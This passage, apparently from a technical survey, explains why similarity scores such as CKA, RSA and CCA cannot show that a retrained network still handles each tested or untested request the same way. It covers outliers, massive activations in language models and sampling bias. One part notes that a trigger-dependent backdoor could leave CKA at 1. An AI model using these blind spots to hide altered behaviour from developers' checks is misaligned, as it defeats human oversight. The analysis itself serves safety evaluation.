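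Experiments with brain recordings show the same weakness. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) gradually adjusted random noise to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys, checking as it changed whether a simple classifier could recover information about the monkeys' task from it. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either color or motion. CKA came close to its maximum of 1 while the classifier still identified the relevant feature less accurately than it did from the real recordings. The researchers attribute this to CKA giving the most weight to the directions with the most variance. In their tests, the artificial data often captured lower-variance directions only when the score was already high.

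They also found that what counts as a good score depends on the similarity measure and the dataset. On a single dataset, the score at which the classifier had recovered most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across measures, and for a single measure it varied between datasets. Their artificial data were an unusually hard test because they were optimized only for a high score. Scores from ordinary networks may be less misleading, but a developer who sees only the score can't rule out that it is just as misleading.

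A milder version of the problem occurs in trained networks. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) reports two models with a high CKA over a test set. Most inputs also had high PNKA scores, but an average of 710 test inputs scored below 0.85, which the CKA value did not reveal.

When a layer is wide and the inputs are few, even unrelated activations can pass a threshold such as 0.9. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) examines CKA in model fingerprinting, which is used to determine whether one model derives from another. Two unrelated sets of random activations reached a CKA of 0.976 with 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, matching the chance formula from Shi and colleagues. In so many dimensions, the activations for different random inputs are nearly at right angles, so both Gram matrices consist mostly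 of each input's similarity with itself, and those entries match whatever the inputs are. Removing this bias lowered the score to 0.001.

Debiasing is worthwhile, but it does not make CKA sensitive to a single input. Debiasing discards each request's similarity with itself, and the misplaced request still appears in only a small fraction of the remaining pairs (0.2% with 1,000 requests).

### A useful property for privacy

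Statisticians have studied this insensitivity for a different purpose. Differential privacy is a method of publishing results about a dataset without revealing whether any particular person's record was in it. The publisher adds random noise to each result. The amount needed depends on the result's sensitivity, which is the most the result can change when one record changes. A less sensitive result needs less noise, so it stays more accurate.

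*Differentially Private Permutation Tests* (2023) works out the sensitivity of HSIC, the quantity that CKA normalizes. The paper defines HSIC as the square root of the version given earlier, apart from a small difference in scaling. If both kernels take values between 0 and 1, as the RBF kernel does, replacing one input changes this quantity by at most

$$\frac{4(n-1)}{n^2}$$

For 1,000 inputs, the limit is just under 0.004. The paper also proves that, for a class of kernels including the RBF kernel, some replacements change the score by at least $4(n-2.5)/n^2$, so the limit can barely be lowered. *Differentially Private Joint Independence Test* (2025) extends the analysis to more than two sets of variables and finds that the sensitivity still shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

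Privacy researchers want a published statistic to barely change when one person's record changes, because this protects that record. In a safety check, the same insensitivity conceals a single input, so a developer who wants assurance about a particular request needs a measure that changes noticeably when that request changes.

The HSIC limit does not directly give a limit on CKA, because CKA also divides by the HSIC of each view with itself, and those values can be small. The HSIC limit also does not cover linear CKA in general, because dot products can be arbitrarily large, so one input with very large activations can dominate the score.

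A narrow RBF kernel gives individual inputs somewhat more influence. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models on subsets of ImageNet. Most versions of CKA stabilized at 10 images per class, but the narrowest RBF kernel needed more. The researchers conclude that measures focused on close neighbors depend more on the specific images used. However, the limit on HSIC also applies to narrow kernels, and kernel width makes no difference in the example with two groups of requests.

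### The most one input can do to RSA

RSA compares lists of distances between pairs of inputs. A set of $n$ inputs has $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each input belongs to $k = n-1$ of them, a fraction $2/n$ of the total. With 1,000 inputs, each input belongs to 999 of the 499,500 pairs.

Start with two views that rank all the distances in the same order, so that Spearman's correlation is 1, and then move one input anywhere at all in the second view. If there are no ties, the correlation becomes

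$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the number of places by which a pair's rank changes. The moved input's $k$ pairs can each change by at most $N$ places, which adds at most $kN^2$ to the sum. All other pairs keep their order relative to one another. Each of them can shift by at most $k$ places, as the moved input's pairs jump from one side of it to the other, and together they add at most $Nk^2$. The total drop is therefore at most about

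$$\frac{6(kN^2 + Nk^2)}{N^3} = \frac{12}{n} + \frac{24}{n^2}$$

For large $n$ the second term is negligible, leaving $12/n$. The correlation cannot fall below about 0.988 with 1,000 inputs, or below about 0.96 with 300, a more typical number of prompts.

Although the derivation is crude, some inputs come close to the limit. One example is an input at the center of a cloud of other inputs in many dimensions, all roughly the same distance from each other. The central input's distances to the others are the shortest in the list. If it moves far outside the cloud, they become the longest, and the correlation falls by nearly $12/n$. Moving it farther has no further effect, because the ranks cannot change any more. The request that changed sides in the earlier example lowered the correlation by about $4/n$, a third of the limit.

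Even a noticeable drop would be hard to attribute to one input, because each pair used in the score involves two inputs. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) face this problem in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* when they estimate the uncertainty of an RSA score. The inputs do not influence the score independently, so the variance cannot be calculated as if $n$ inputs were $n$ separate measurements. Instead, they draw many new samples from the original inputs, with repeats allowed, and recompute the whole score each time.

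### The most one input can do to CCA

For CCA, the limit depends on $p$, the number of neurons in the narrower view. We assume that each view has fewer neurons than inputs and that, after centering, no neuron's activations are a weighted sum of the others' (full column rank).

CCA depends only on a view's column space, the set of all columns that weighted sums of its neurons can produce. If a view has $q$ neurons and we add a vector $\delta$ to one input's row, a weighted sum with weights $w$ changes only for that input, by $\delta \cdot w$. This change is zero when $w$ is at right angles to $\delta$. There are $q-1$ independent choices of such weights, so the old and new column spaces share at least $q-1$ dimensions and can differ in only one direction.

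Kornblith and colleagues express the score in a form that makes the consequence easy to see:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_F^2}{p}$$

The columns of $Q_X$ form an orthonormal basis for the column space of $X$, and the columns of $Q_Y$ form one for the column space of $Y$. We can choose these bases so that the change replaces only one column. Each column contributes between 0 and 1 to the numerator, depending on how much of it lies in the other view's column space. The numerator can therefore change by at most 1, and the score by at most $1/p$.

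In a layer with 1,000 neurons, moving one input's activations anywhere, however far, changes the score by at most 0.001. Moving the activations of 50 inputs changes it by at most 0.05, so a perfect score would stay at 0.95 or above. The same limits apply if a study averages the correlations without squaring them.

The protection comes from averaging over many directions, so a single canonical correlation does not have it. *Gene Shaving using influence function of a kernel method* (2018) gives a formula for the effect of one observation on one squared correlation in kernel CCA, which includes ordinary CCA as a special case. Let $u$ and $v$ be the observation's positions on the two matched weighted sums, in standard deviations from the mean. When the correlation $\rho$ is 1, the formula reduces to $-(u-v)^2$, and dividing by the number of observations $n$ gives approximately the change from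 one observation. The request that switched sides has $u = 1$ and $v = -1$, so the squared correlation drops by about $4/n$. For 1,000 requests, the drop is 0.004, which agrees with the exact calculation.

A developer could therefore learn more from the separate correlations than from their average, especially if one of them corresponded to harmfulness. Even then, the developer could not tell from the drop of 0.004 which request caused it.

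### What score would vouch for every tested input

Since 0.99 is too low to rule out misplaced inputs, we can ask how high CKA would have to be. CKA is a cosine, so if we scale the two centered Gram matrices to length 1 and call them $A$ and $B$, the usual relation between distance and cosine gives

$$\|A-B\|_F^2 = 2(1-\mathrm{CKA})$$

The left-hand side adds up the squared differences in every row, and row $i$ holds the similarities of input $i$ to all the inputs. In the worst case, nearly all of the difference belongs to one input. Let $e$ be that input's relative row error, meaning the length of the difference between its rows in $A$ and $B$ divided by the length of its row in $A$. An input with an average share of the total has a squared row length of $1/n$. Its error is sure to stay below $e$ only if $2(1-\mathrm{CKA})$ is below about $e^2/n$, which means

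$$1-\mathrm{CKA} < \frac{e^2}{2n}$$

With $e = 0.5$, an input's row could still be off by half its length. The table compares the CKA that would guarantee this limit with the CKA that remains after one request changes sides.

| Number of tested inputs | CKA after one request changes sides | CKA that guarantees a row error below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.961 | 0.99875 |
| 300 | 0.987 | 0.99958 |
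| 1,000 | 0.9960 | 0.999875 |
| 10,000 | 0.9996 | 0.9999875 |

The required score rises with the number of inputs. Testing more inputs makes the score a better summary of the whole set, but it also makes one bad case harder to detect from the score.

The threshold is strict because the worst case can occur. Suppose 10,000 requests have the original two-sided arrangement, and the second view gains a neuron with an activation of about 7 for one request and 0 for all others. That request's row error is 0.5, and CKA is 0.9999875. A request that changes sides is somewhat easier to detect. Its row points in the opposite direction, so its row error is about 2, and the disagreement appears in both its row and its column. CKA therefore drops by about $4/n$, twice the $2/n$ from the worst-case formula.

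A high CKA score guarantees even less about inputs close to the average. If an input moves halfway toward the average activation, its row in the linear Gram matrix becomes half as long, so its share of the matrix's total squared norm falls to a quarter. CKA must then be four times closer to 1 to give the same guarantee.

A lower score still supports a weaker conclusion about most of the tested inputs. If all inputs have equal shares, the fraction with a row error of at least $e$ is at most $2(1-\mathrm{CKA})/e^2$. At a CKA of 0.99, this bound is 8% for an error of 0.5, so at least 92% of the inputs have a smaller error, but the developer cannot tell from the score which ones.

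A CKA score also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across inputs. A score of 0.95 could mean that every input's row is off by about 32%, or that 1.3% of the requests have changed sides while the rest have hardly moved. The first might be harmless drift, but the second could be a serious safety failure.

### A score of exactly 1

The uncertainty about tested inputs disappears when CKA is exactly 1. The two centered Gram matrices are then the same apart from a positive factor. A Gram matrix determines the distance between any two inputs, since

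$$\|x_i-x_j\|^2 = K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$$

All the distances in one view are therefore the same multiple of the distances in the other. Williams and colleagues reach this conclusion from another direction by showing that the angle whose cosine is CKA satisfies the mathematical requirements for a distance. An angle of zero means that the two representations are equivalent. For linear CKA, as *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) explains, equivalence allows for a shift, a rotation or reflection, and a change of overall scale. In the earlier example, one harmful request could not sit on the harmless side unless it had been there in the first view too. (All the requests could still have swapped sides together.)

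Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) note in *SOTAlign*, which presents a method for matching image and language models, that maximizing CKA pushes two tables of similarities to match entirely. They considered this too demanding for their purpose because they wanted one table to guide the training of the other without dictating every entry. But a developer who accepts a CKA of 0.95 is not requiring the tables to match entirely.

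Even a perfect score provides no information about an untested input, which has no row in either activation matrix. Suppose further training adds a neuron that outputs zero until its incoming signal passes a threshold, and no tested request reaches that threshold. The neuron's column contains only zeros, so CKA between the old and new layers is exactly 1, however many requests the developer tests. A new request that passes the threshold could produce an activation of any size.

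*Contravariance Theory* has a formal counterpart to this example. It counts a neuron of this type as used only if the inputs fall on both sides of its threshold and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. Removing an unused neuron, and adjusting the rest of the network if necessary, leaves the results on those inputs unchanged. Those inputs therefore cannot show what the neuron would do on the other side of its threshold. A backdoor (a hidden behavior that appears only when a request contains a secret trigger) could depend on such a neuron and have no effect on CKA if no tested request contained the trigger.

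## How one input with large activations can decide the score

One misplaced input barely changes CKA when its activations are about as large as those of the other inputs. An input with very large activations can change linear CKA much more, because dot products grow with the length of the activations (the square root of the sum of their squares). If one input's activations are 10 times as long as the others', its dot product with itself is 100 times as large. CKA's normalization squares these dot products, so this one counts 10,000 times as much as an ordinary input's. Such an outlier can lower the score if it is large in only one of the two representations being compared, or raise it if it is large in both.

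### An outlier in one view

Suppose one neuron has an activation of +1 for half of 1,000 requests and −1 for the other half. The two views are identical, so CKA is 1. Now add a second neuron to the second view, with an activation of 100 for one request and 0 for the rest. After centering, the squares of the new neuron's activations add up to 9,990, compared with 1,000 for the old neuron, and the products of the two neurons' activations add up to 100. Therefore

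$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1000^2+100^2}{1000\sqrt{1000^2+2\cdot 100^2+9990^2}} \approx 0.10$$

The activations for the other 999 requests have not changed. If the next layer's weights on the new neuron are zero, the network's output is the same as before for every request, including the one whose activations changed.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They start with centered activations $X$ and make a copy in which some inputs stay where they are and all the others move the same distance $c$ in the same direction. As $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

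$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the fraction of inputs that stay, $\bar{x}_S$ is the average activation of those inputs in the original, and $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length over all inputs. PR is the participation ratio of the original activations, their effective number of directions. The formula does not depend on the direction of the move. After a long enough move, the copy consists of two distant groups, and its Gram matrix depends almost entirely on which group each input belongs to. CKA then measures how much of the original variation lies between those two groups, which is usually not much.

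A corollary covers a single input. Moving one input has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way, because centering removes any shift that all inputs share. We can therefore set $\rho = 1/n$, which gives

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}$$

For an input of average length in a test set of 10,000, with a participation ratio of 100, the limit is 0.001. A larger test set lowers the limit.

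Davari and colleagues first experimented with artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and another 10,000 from a second cube next to it, then shifted the second cube in a random direction. Every point kept its position relative to the others in its cube, and the cubes remained separate, yet linear CKA between the original and shifted points soon fell below 0.2. The theorem explains this drop, since it gives a limit of about 0.11 for these cubes.

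They also tested a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, using activations from its last layer before the output for 10,000 training images. When they moved the activations of every image in one class in a direction that kept the classes separable, CKA between the original and moved versions quickly dropped to around 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's activations also made CKA low, but only over a much longer distance. Their plot covers distances up to 5,000, and they acknowledge that the distance needed was relatively high.

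The size of the test set explains why. If an input moves in a direction along which nothing else varies, the distance that cuts CKA to one half is about

$$1.3\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}}}$$

times the typical length of the activations. With a participation ratio of 10, this is 23 typical lengths for 1,000 inputs and 74 for 10,000. An input that is only two or three times as far out as the others would hardly affect the score. Whether the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on whether real networks produce activations this extreme.

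A developer who sees a low score can't conclude that the network processes most inputs differently, or even that it processes the outlier differently in a way that affects the output. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce chosen patterns of CKA scores with little loss of accuracy. For a safety argument, though, the more dangerous error is a high score that doesn't reflect how the network processes the inputs of interest.

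### An outlier in both views

Suppose each of 1,000 ordinary requests has an activation vector of length 1 in both views. In the first view, a neuron has an activation of +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. In the second, a neuron has an activation of +1 for long requests and −1 for short ones. If all four combinations of harmfulness and request length are equally common, CKA is exactly 0.

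Now add one more request, and give each view a second neuron with an activation of 100 for this request and 0 for all the others. The first neuron is 0 for the added request in both views. The second neurons match perfectly, and their centered squares add up to 9,990 in each view. The first neurons contribute 1,000 to each view's own total but nothing to the agreement between views, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{9990^2}{9990^2+1000^2} \approx 0.990$$

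One request raised the score from 0 to 0.99 while the other 1,000 stayed the same. If the two views had also matched perfectly on those 1,000, CKA would have been 1, only 0.01 higher. The outlier would have the same effect if it pointed in different directions in the two views, because CKA ignores rotations.

The score rises steeply with the length of the shared outlier:

| Length of the shared outlier | Linear CKA |
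|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

These lengths assume that the ordinary activations all vary along one line, which gives them as much weight as possible. If they vary equally in 100 directions, and those directions are still unrelated between the views, an outlier of length 10 is enough to raise CKA to about 0.50.

This distortion has misled researchers studying real networks. CKA maps of very wide or deep image networks often show a large block of consecutive layers that seem nearly identical. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith traced these blocks to a small group of images, which they call dominant datapoints (*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, 2022).

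A layer's first principal component is the direction along which its activations vary most. Linear CKA weights directions by variance, so if the first component explains nearly all the variance in both layers being compared, it almost entirely determines the score. Within a block of layers, most images had small values on this component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. The same few images had these large values in layer after layer, which gave the layers high CKA scores with each other.

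These images shared little except a simple feature, such as a blue background. Another network with the same design but different random starting weights responded to white backgrounds instead. An image filled entirely with the preferred color produced even larger activations than the photograph it came from. In a network trained on microscope images of lymph nodes, clear pink backgrounds produced the large activations.

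To test the explanation, Nguyen and colleagues removed the most dominant images and recalculated CKA for three training runs of ResNet-164, an image network with 164 layers. Removing the top 10% of images eliminated the block in all three runs, and in one run removing 1% was enough. The networks had not changed, so the apparent similarity of the layers came from those images. The same mechanism also lowered scores between separately trained networks, because each had its own dominant images, and this could make the networks look too different from each other.

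The blocks do not seem necessary for good performance either. When Nguyen and colleagues penalized layers for putting too much variance into one component, the blocks disappeared, and ResNet-164 reached 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.4% under ordinary training. They mostly tested large networks trained on small datasets and left language models for later work.

### Very large activations in language models

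Language models produce outliers far more extreme than a blue photograph. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues measured activation lengths in six models reading math problems. In the middle layers, the length of the first token's activations jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Researchers call such values massive activations. Within each model, the jump occurred at the same layer regardless of the text.

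The paper also proves that, in a table with one row per token, the strongest direction accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length, where $M$ is the squared length of the first token's row and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all other rows. With 128 tokens and a first row 1,000 times as long as each of the others, that share is over 99.98%. Centering does not solve the problem, because it subtracts only 1/128 of the first token's activations from its own row.

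If two views share such a token, then by the formula for a shared outlier, their CKA would be within 0.0000001 of 1 even if their activations for the other 127 tokens were unrelated. They are likely to share one because *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that in nearly all the models it tests, the first token gets massive activations, whichever token it is. The first token can attend only to itself, so its path through the early layers hardly depends on the prompt. Periods and newlines can develop massive activations in a similar way.

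Using one row per prompt does not necessarily help. Suppose a researcher averages the activations over all tokens, and the first token always contributes the same vector of length 1,000. That vector's contribution to the average has length 100 for a 10-token prompt but only 50 for a 20-token prompt. CKA between two layers could then be high mainly because each prompt has the same number of tokens in both. Using only the last token's activations excludes the first token, but a prompt that ends in a period might still produce an outlier.

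*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an inflated CKA score in practice. The researchers trained a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate a larger one with 4 billion. Before this training, CKA between their middle layers was already 0.99, although the small model scored 24.5 on a set of math problems and the large one 82.9. A few dimensions with massive activations dominated the comparison. When the researchers masked those dimensions, a related measure, the average cosine between the two models' activations after a projection to equal width, fell from 0.88 to 0.29. This drop is stronger evidence of an inflated score than the gap in math ability, since two models could share their middle layers' geometry and differ elsewhere.

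Large activations may also push scores down. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared the middle layers of two language models with different designs. CKA was 0.013–0.015 for the trained models and 0.81–0.82 for untrained versions with random weights. If training makes models more alike, the trained models should have scored higher. They did score higher on a measure based on whether each input had the same nearest neighbors in both models, with 0.18–0.30 for the trained models and 0.05–0.06 for the untrained ones.

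The paper attributes the reversal to a few dimensions with very large activations. This is plausible, but the comparison used only 24 pairs of concepts, and chance agreement inflates ordinary CKA in small samples. That inflation could account for much of the 0.81 in the untrained models. Cárdenas Piepereit had already excluded the first token from the average, because including it gave a cosine of about 1 for almost any two words.

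### What the remedies cost

Researchers can limit the influence of outliers in several ways. They can scale each input's activations to length 1 before computing CKA, which is the same as using a cosine kernel. They can use an RBF kernel, which treats all distant points as about equally dissimilar, or a rank-based method such as RSA. They can also remove the outlying inputs or neurons.

The table shows these remedies applied to the two examples above. In the first, the views share an outlier of length 100 but are unrelated on the other 1,000 requests. In the second, the views are identical except that one of the 1,000 requests has moved 100 units.

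| Method | Shared outlier, the rest unrelated | Outlier in one view, the rest identical |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.990 | 0.101 |
| Linear CKA after scaling each input to length 1 | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| RBF CKA (bandwidth equal to the median distance) | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, rank correlation) | 0.007 | 0.995 |
| Linear CKA without the outlier's neuron | 0.000 | 1.000 |

All four remedies give a sensible summary of the set as a whole. But in the second column, where one request has moved to a completely different part of activation space, they all still give scores of at least 0.995. Only linear CKA clearly reflected the move, and it did so by overstating how much the other requests changed.

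Scaling activations to length 1 also discards information. If a request's activations grow from length 1 to length 100 without changing direction, the scaled activations stay the same, although the later layers may respond very differently. Scaling doesn't fully remove the influence of a group of outliers that share a direction, either. Nguyen and colleagues found that a cosine kernel still divided the images into a dominant group and everything else. In one batch of 128 images, 14 were dominant, too many to be negligible even when every image has equal weight. With every kernel they tried, any remaining blocks disappeared only after they removed the dominant images.

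RBF CKA depends heavily on the kernel's bandwidth. In the experiment with two cubes, Davari and colleagues found that it also fell below 0.2 when the bandwidth was the median distance between points or half of it. At a fifth of the median distance, the shift had no effect, probably because CKA would be close to 1 for nearly any two arrangements of the points. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all the points in a cube are about equally far apart, so at this bandwidth the similarity of two different points is around $e^{-12.5}$, or 0.000004. Each point's similarity to itself then dominates the Gram matrix, as it did for random activations in a wide layer. Narrow kernels also need more data. The narrowest one in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* required about 30,000 images and still varied slightly more than linear CKA.

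Trimming is common in work on language models. Chan and colleagues, citing Davari and colleagues, remove the five dimensions with the highest variance before comparing clean and altered text. They choose the five from the clean activations, so a dimension that becomes extreme only on the altered text could remain in the comparison and lower the score. Removing the first token also solves the problem only partly. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that running the models without their special start token eliminated massive activations in three older Gemma models but only shrank them in three Gemma 3 models. Removing the token also made all the Gemma models worse at predicting text.

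Dimensions that distort a similarity score may therefore still matter to the model. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues left the massive dimensions out of the training signal that pulled the small model's activations toward the large model's, the small model's final score on the math problems fell from 11.3 to 5.6. The score should have risen if those dimensions had merely been misleading. If a developer trims inputs rather than dimensions, the most unusual request drops out of the comparison, even though it may be the one that most needs checking.

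Rank-based methods have the clearest guarantees. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index that takes three inputs at a time and checks whether the same one of the other two is closer to the first in both views. The score is the fraction of triplets for which this holds. If ties are rare, unrelated views score about 0.5, regardless of the number of inputs or neurons. A second index takes four inputs at a time, in two separate pairs, and compares the distances within the pairs.

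Soares and colleagues prove that outliers can change these scores only through the comparisons that include them. A single input belongs to a fraction $3/n$ of the triplets and $4/n$ of the sets of four. With 1,000 inputs, moving one of them any distance can therefore change the triplet index by at most 0.003 and the index based on sets of four by at most 0.004. This limit protects the scores against outliers and corrupted data, as the paper says, but it also means that a single misplaced request barely changes them.

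Weighting the inputs differently cannot avoid this tradeoff. Suppose a score is a weighted average of how well the views agree on each input. The weights add up to 1, so at most 10 of 1,000 inputs can have a weight of 0.1 or more. A developer could give one request a large weight, but would have to know in advance which request to suspect. Linear CKA in effect weights inputs by activation size, and a harmful request may not have large activations.

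## What a score estimates about a population of inputs

The previous calculations treated a score as describing only the tested inputs. Researchers usually want to generalize, so they treat the tested inputs as a sample and the score as an estimate of the score they would get from all inputs of that kind. A developer can then legitimately reason from tested inputs to untested ones, but only about averages and proportions.

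### CKA for a whole population

Suppose inputs come from a probability distribution $P$, such as all the prompts that users send in a month. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, define CKA for such a population. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations for input $x$ in the first view. The centered similarity of two inputs is

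$$\bar k(x,x') = (\phi(x)-\mathbb{E}\,\phi)\cdot(\phi(x')-\mathbb{E}\,\phi)$$

and $\bar h(x,x')$ is the same quantity for the second view. Population CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}_P = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\bar k(x,x')\,\bar h(x,x')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\bar k(x,x')^2]\;\mathbb{E}[\bar h(x,x')^2]}}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two independent draws from $P$. This is the earlier formula with sums over tested pairs replaced by averages over random pairs.

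Changing the second network's activations by any amount on a set of inputs that has probability zero leaves population CKA the same. The average activation doesn't change, and a random pair has zero probability of including an input from that set, so all three averages stay the same. Two networks can therefore have a population CKA of exactly 1 and still process some possible inputs completely differently.

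Real prompts are finite strings of text, so each has a positive probability, but that probability can be tiny. If a trigger phrase appears in one prompt in a billion, about two random pairs in a billion include such a prompt. The norm of its activation vector would have to be roughly 30,000 times the usual norm to have a large effect on linear CKA.

In the earlier example with harmful and harmless requests, if harmful requests that have moved to the harmless side make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all requests, population CKA is $(1-2\varepsilon)/(1+2\varepsilon)$. This value does not depend on the number of tested requests, so testing more of them improves the estimate but does not make population CKA more sensitive to rare failures.

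Population CKA also depends on the choice of population. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, the same pairs of image models had different scores on different datasets.

### Why small samples inflate the score

In a wide layer, each input's similarity with itself can dominate ordinary CKA, as in the earlier example of random activations. Population CKA has almost no such self-pairs, because two independent draws from a large population are almost never the same input.

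Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA of two unrelated sets of random activations with $p_1$ and $p_2$ neurons:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_1}{p_1+n+1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{p_2+n+1}}$$

For 300 prompts and 4,096 neurons in each view, this is 0.932, although the population value is 0. Murphy and colleagues also compared image networks with recordings of people's brains as they looked at pictures. When they shuffled the pictures so that the rows no longer matched, ordinary CKA fell only slightly for fMRI scans and not at all for magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. With the correct matching, it was slightly positive for the fMRI scans but still about zero for the magnetic recordings, where ordinary CKA had indicated a similarity.

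*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a representation or breaking the correspondence between the inputs increased ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA did not show this false improvement.

The inflation also affects views that really are related. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* considers two views that share part of their signal, with activations that vary equally in all $p$ directions. If their population CKA is $c$, the score from $n$ inputs is roughly

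$$\frac{nc+p}{n+p}$$

The paper proves that the score approaches 1 as $p$ grows with $n$ fixed. The approximation for finite $p$ follows from the same setup. With a population CKA of 0.25, $n = 300$ prompts and $p = 4{,}096$ neurons, the score is about 0.949, which a developer could easily mistake for near-perfect agreement.

Sampling too few neurons lowers the score once researchers have corrected for the number of inputs. This matters mostly in neuroscience, where an experiment records only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. Chun and colleagues consider two perfectly aligned populations of neurons whose activity varies equally in 300 directions. If researchers record 200 neurons from each population, the formula predicts an average score of about 0.40 instead of 1. A developer who records every neuron in a layer does not have this problem.

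### A distance that can be estimated without bias

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true value. Despite its name, the unbiased variant of CKA does not quite meet this standard. *Centered Kernel Distance* proves that no estimator of CKA can, and studies a closely related quantity for which an unbiased estimator exists. The centered kernel distance (CKD) uses the same two similarities as population CKA, but subtracts one from the other:

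$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar k(x,x')-\bar h(x,x'))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[\bar k^2]+\mathbb{E}[\bar h^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\bar k\bar h]$$

In this definition, each similarity is an average over neurons, so networks of different widths can be compared. CKD is zero when essentially every pair of inputs has the same similarity in both views. Unlike CKA, it changes if all the activations in one view double.

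Estimating the square of a population's mean is a simpler problem that shows how to remove the bias. Squaring the sample mean gives an estimate that is too high on average, because random errors in either direction become positive when squared. Multiplying two different draws avoids this, since the average product of two independent draws is exactly the squared mean. Averaging the products over all pairs of different draws reduces the noise. Statisticians call this kind of average a U-statistic.

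The estimator for CKD² works the same way. Each term uses four different inputs and two different neurons from each network, so no input or neuron is multiplied by itself where that would introduce bias. Each term's expected value is the true CKD², so the average of all the terms is also unbiased.

CKA divides one average by the square root of the product of two others, and this division causes the difficulty. The proof in *Centered Kernel Distance* starts with two response patterns, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, that are uncorrelated across inputs. Every neuron in the first network follows $\varphi_1$. Each neuron in the second follows $\varphi_1$ with probability $p$ and $\varphi_2$ otherwise, which gives

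$$\mathrm{CKA}_P = \frac{p}{\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}}$$

The only information about $p$ in an experiment is how many of the second network's $N$ sampled neurons follow $\varphi_1$. This count has a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimator is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $N$. The formula for CKA is not a polynomial in $p$, so no estimator's average can equal CKA across a range of values of $p$.

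This proof relies on sampling neurons, but the conclusion also holds when a developer records every neuron. In the example with requests on the wrong side, each sampled request is misplaced with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average of any estimator is a polynomial in $\varepsilon$. Population CKA is $(1-2\varepsilon)/(1+2\varepsilon)$, which is not a polynomial, so no estimator's average can equal it for every $\varepsilon$.

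### Why the average is easy to learn

Because the CKD² estimator is unbiased, its expected squared error is just its variance. For $n$ inputs and $p_1$ and $p_2$ sampled neurons, *Centered Kernel Distance* proves that

$$\mathrm{Var} < C\,\big[\mathrm{CKD}^2\, r + r^2\big], \qquad r = \frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{p_2}$$

The squared error shrinks in proportion to $r$ when the networks differ and to $r^2$ when they are identical. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons from each network, $r$ is 0.003, and increasing the inputs to a million would reduce it only to about 0.002. The paper therefore recommends sampling similar numbers of inputs and neurons. If a developer records every neuron, only the number of inputs limits the accuracy.

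The number of ways in which inputs can vary, called their intrinsic dimension $D$, does not appear in $r$. It does matter for a more detailed question, namely how one neuron responds to each possible input. The squared error in estimating that response function shrinks only as

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{2\beta/(2\beta+D)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how smooth the function is. The table shows how many times more inputs it takes to cut the squared error by a factor of ten if $\beta$ is 2. The column for CKD² assumes that the networks differ and that the number of neurons is not the limit.

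| Intrinsic dimension of the inputs | CKD² | One neuron's response function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 18 times |
| 10 | 10 times | 3,200 times |
| 100 | 10 times | $10^{26}$ times |

A random sample of 1,000 voters gives a good estimate of a party's support in a large country, but the pollster learns very little about how any particular person outside the sample will vote. CKD is similarly easy to estimate because it is a single average. But many different response functions have the same average, so a developer cannot learn from an accurate estimate of CKD what the network does with each input.

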